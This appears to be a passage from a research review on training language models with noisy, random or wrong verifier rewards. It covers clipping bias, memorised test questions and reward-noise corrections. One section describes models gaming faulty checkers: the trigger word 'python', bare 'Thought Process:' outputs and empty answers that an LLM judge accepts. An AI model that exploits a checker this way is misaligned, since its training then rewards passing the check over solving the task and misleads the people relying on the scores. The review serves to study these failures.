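| Answers that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The random reward is noise that carries no information, since a fresh coin toss decides each verdict. The wrong labels are fixed, systematic errors. To get them, Shao and colleagues took the untrained model's most common answer to each question and kept the questions on which that answer was wrong.

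The gains depended on the model and the test. With random or wrong rewards, the accuracy of models from two other families, Llama3 and OLMo2, mostly stayed the same or fell. On AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5-Math was trained, rewards other than the correct one changed that model's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for a share of the questions, so that correct answers to those questions failed and wrong ones passed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with PPO. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent with 40 per cent of questions flipped, compared with 75.85 per cent without flips. It learned nothing when half were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped.

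The starting score of 4.82 per cent makes the gain look larger than it probably was. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B before training, and differences in prompts or answer extraction may explain much of the gap between the two scores. If so, some of the improvement came from presenting answers in the form the checker expects. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of the literature, including the work of Shao and colleagues. They argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples.

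### Existing habits, clipping and memorised questions

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code and then predict the output, although it could not run the code. It initially did this in 65 per cent of its answers. Answers with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, this shift would account for roughly half of the reported gain, raising overall accuracy to about 59 per cent.

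Much of the gain did not require training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Other behaviours besides writing code also helped, since rewarding answers that matched wrong labels still produced the full gain on MATH-500 when answers containing Python received no reward.

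A coin-toss reward doesn't favour code, so something else must make the model write more of it. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers and compares the current probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, a good reward no longer pushes it up, and once it has fallen by more than 20 per cent, a bad reward no longer pushes it down.

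Without clipping, random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down. Clipping removes the upward pushes when the probability is above an upper limit, and the downward pushes when it is below a lower limit. A token with an original probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and the model can cross either. A token at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so it never crosses the upper limit, and clipping can only push it up. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many steps, the model concentrates on what it already tends to write.

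Their experiments support this account. With clipping, the average token probability and the share of answers with code both increased. Without clipping, there was no gain on average, although individual runs sometimes improved or deteriorated sharply. In the two-action example, where pure noise also trained the policy, the policy came to favour one action purely by chance. Clipping biases that outcome towards the model's existing tendencies. This is a form of implicit regularisation, because training favours some answers even though all earn the same reward on average. However, it is unrelated to flatness, and it improves accuracy only if the existing tendencies are good.

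The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute such gains to clipping and state that they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes part of this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. In its account, clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Lower entropy can stabilise training, but it may also cause the policy to settle on a poor solution, so the paper treats entropy as a regulariser and not as a substitute for informative rewards.

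*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On new problems, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) goes further by linking particular layers of the network to a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and the model may have learned to solve some of these.

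These explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen a memorised answer as easily as a habit of writing code. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping rules, and Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved.

### Wrong labels that were right

In March 2026, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong labels used by Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to match equivalent answers written in different notation. Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set with language models and manual samples, and removed the 16.4 per cent of labels they judged correct. That left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

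After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels. It scored 10 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two competition tests. Training on wrong labels worked no better than rewarding format alone. Averaged over five tests, the accuracy gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

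Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but part of the disagreement is about which baseline to use. Shao and colleagues emphasised the gain over the untrained model, whereas Zhu and Kang focused on the loss relative to correct labels, which was already 5 points in the original experiment. Even on cleaned data, the model trained on wrong labels did slightly better than the untrained one with one attempt per question, but it did up to 6.1 points worse with several. This suggests that training made the model more consistent without enabling it to solve more problems.

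These wrong labels are easy to learn because they are the model's own mistakes. During training, the model's average reward was 149 per cent higher than with correct labels, and its answers became shorter and less varied.

Random labels, with arbitrary numbers as the stored solutions, did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. GRPO's scaling may be the reason, because it gives a lucky guess a much larger effect on training than an ordinary success. If only one answer in a group of 16 matches the arbitrary number, it receives a normalised reward of about +3.9, and the others receive −0.26.

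Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. In a random sample of 600 training examples, they found and corrected errors in 372 (62 per cent). Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original sample than on the corrected one. The test set had also been corrected, so errors in it cannot explain the difference.

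Lv and colleagues' result is consistent with these losses because the errors differ. A random flip is equally likely to reward any wrong answer, whereas a wrong stored solution rewards the same one every time.

### How random errors shrink the signal

Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the chance that a correct answer fails. If errors depend on nothing else, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

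J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers (ρ⁺ = 0.1) and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones (ρ⁻ = 0.2), correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. Because GRPO only compares answers within a group, the average learning signal is 70 per cent as strong as with a perfect checker.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which noise changes too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, showed that the share of the signal that remains is J times the standard deviation of the true rewards, divided by that of the noisy ones. For the same error rates, this gives:

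| Correct answers before the update | Answers that pass | Share of the signal that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 56% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% |
| 90% | 73% | 47% |
| 99% | 79% | 17% |

Noise weakens learning most on questions the model has nearly mastered, because most of the difference between rewards there comes from the checker's mistakes.

*Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models training as a competition between ways to solve a problem and derives three regimes that depend on the sign of J. When J is positive, noise slows learning in this model but does not change its direction. When J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the rewards contain no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training reinforces them.

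The experiments by Lv and colleagues mostly fit this account. Reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of questions gives J = 0.2, and reversing them for half gives J = 0, where learning stopped. In the 40 per cent case, training can still reinforce skills that help on many questions, because the other 60 per cent have correct rewards. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B does not fit, because J was still 0.4.

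J also leaves out some effects of the type of error. In Rad and colleagues' code generation experiments, training with clean rewards gave a score of 20.8. At J = 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may contribute to this difference. When correct answers are rare, false positives increase that standard deviation more than false negatives do, so the signal is weaker.

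Flipping individual verdicts can also do more harm than flipping whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues flipped all verdicts in up to 15 per cent of groups, and the results stayed within 2 points of the clean result. Flipping 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that if all answers in a group are correct, flipping every verdict still gives them all the same verdict, so the model learns nothing from the group, whereas flipping a single verdict heavily penalises one correct answer.

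### Lower final accuracy under a KL penalty

El Mansouri and colleagues proved that longer training cannot make up for random errors in the checker's verdicts when training includes a KL penalty. The errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy.

The effect is simplest to calculate for Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is correct 20 per cent of the time and β is 0.5. Perfect verdicts then give 65 per cent accuracy, but J = 0.7 gives only 50 per cent, however long training continues. Lowering β to 0.35 would restore the 65 per cent, just as a lower β compensates for randomly flipped preferences.

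This result can't explain every loss. With β = 0.05, the same calculation gives over 99.9 per cent with or without noise. A large gap under such a weak penalty would have to come from a limited number of steps or from less stable training. El Mansouri and colleagues did not use ratio clipping in their main experiments. Gupta and Joshi note that a short test with clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

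The experiments did show lower accuracy. The table gives results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, for two small models trained with Dr. GRPO. The corrected columns give results for a method that compensates for known error rates.

| ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
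| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

### Errors that a model can trigger

A checker with a J close to 1 can still ruin training. Gupta and Joshi describe *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study of random and systematic checker errors on simple arithmetic tasks. Random errors mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent.

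Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of the problems and writes "python" in 1 per cent of its answers. Only 1 per cent of wrong answers pass by mistake, so J is 0.99. But answers with the word always earn 1, while the others earn 0.6 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, all answers earn the same reward, and correctness no longer affects training.

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended on how often the model initially used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did not take over. In the example above, such a trigger would bring an extra reward of 0.2 instead of 0.4, falling to 0.05 once the model solved 90 per cent of the problems without it.

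Models also find such triggers in real checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge, a language model, tended to accept phrases that usually introduce an explanation. After training, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Li, Wu and Liu found that 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

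Not every systematic error has this effect. Some unit tests for programming tasks accepted faulty programs. This inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on a stricter test, apparently because the policy had found no way to produce more of those programs. False negatives can also shape behaviour. Models learned to answer in Chinese when a checker rejected answers in English. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends more on whether the policy can reproduce the error than on how often the checker errs.

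This resembles the over-optimisation of reward models, but a policy can exploit a checker's error only if its answers sometimes trigger that error. Because the policy's answers change as it learns, an error rate measured before training may be a poor guide to the danger.

### Corrections and what they assume

If the error rates are known, a simple formula makes the average reward correct again:

corrected reward = (verdict − ρ⁺)/J

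The verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the correction changes these rewards to 1.29 and −0.14, so that correct answers earn exactly 1 on average and wrong ones 0. But it also magnifies the noise. The variance of a correct answer's reward is 0.33 with these error rates and 25 with ρ⁺ = 0.4 and ρ⁻ = 0.5. In standard GRPO, the correction alone has no effect because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also estimate what the standard deviation would be without noise.

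To estimate the error rates of real reward models, they set aside 20 per cent of the training data and made half of the correct solutions wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs. One reward model rejected 39.2 per cent of correct solutions and accepted 2 per cent of wrong ones. Correcting for these rates raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. The estimates could be too optimistic if artificial mistakes are easier to detect than the policy's own.

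A method by Cai and colleagues requires only the false-negative rate, which a small second model can estimate during training by rechecking about a tenth of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected certain formats. But it did not help in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong stored solutions, even when it was given the true error rates.

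Both methods assume that the same error rates apply to many questions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time and gives other wrong answers 20 per cent of the time. If the stored solution is that particular wrong answer, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts 71 per cent of wrong answers, so J is −0.71 for this question. A correction based on the average J still rewards the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang also tried four other variants of GRPO with half of the labels wrong, and all of them scored at least 3 points below training on clean data.

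Errors that a model can trigger need a different remedy. Li, Wu and Liu prevented the collapses by training a judge to reject the triggers they had discovered, but new triggers found in a later search still worked 9 to 31 per cent of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with a reliable one. When they used the reliable one every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

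### Were noisy rewards ever better than clean ones?

In these experiments, training on uncorrected wrong verdicts never clearly outperformed training on correct ones. Shao and colleagues' random rewards improved on the untrained model, but not on training with correct rewards. In Gupta and Joshi's table of 16 training studies, checker errors also never clearly improved accuracy over clean training. Wei and colleagues did improve on clean rewards by adding tie-breaking noise to GRPO rewards, but the noise was too small to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

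The only apparent exception is Llama-3.2-1B trained on corrected rewards. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, it reached 71.0 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation. This is plausible because a corrected reward equals the true reward plus an error that averages to zero, much like zero-mean label noise. But they did not test this explanation, and none of the corrected Qwen3-0.6B runs in the same table beat clean rewards.

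A simpler possible explanation is that the correction acted as a change in training settings. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so a correction with a single pair of error rates only multiplies every reward difference by 1/J. For plain gradient steps, this is the same as raising the learning rate by 43 per cent and lowering β by 30 per cent. These changes alone took the noisy run from 59.8 to 71.0 per cent, so the result is very sensitive to the training settings, to chance or to both. The clean run might have improved as much with different settings. Testing for regularisation would require repeated runs with tuned settings and a comparison of accuracy on training and test questions.

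The range of models and tasks is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.
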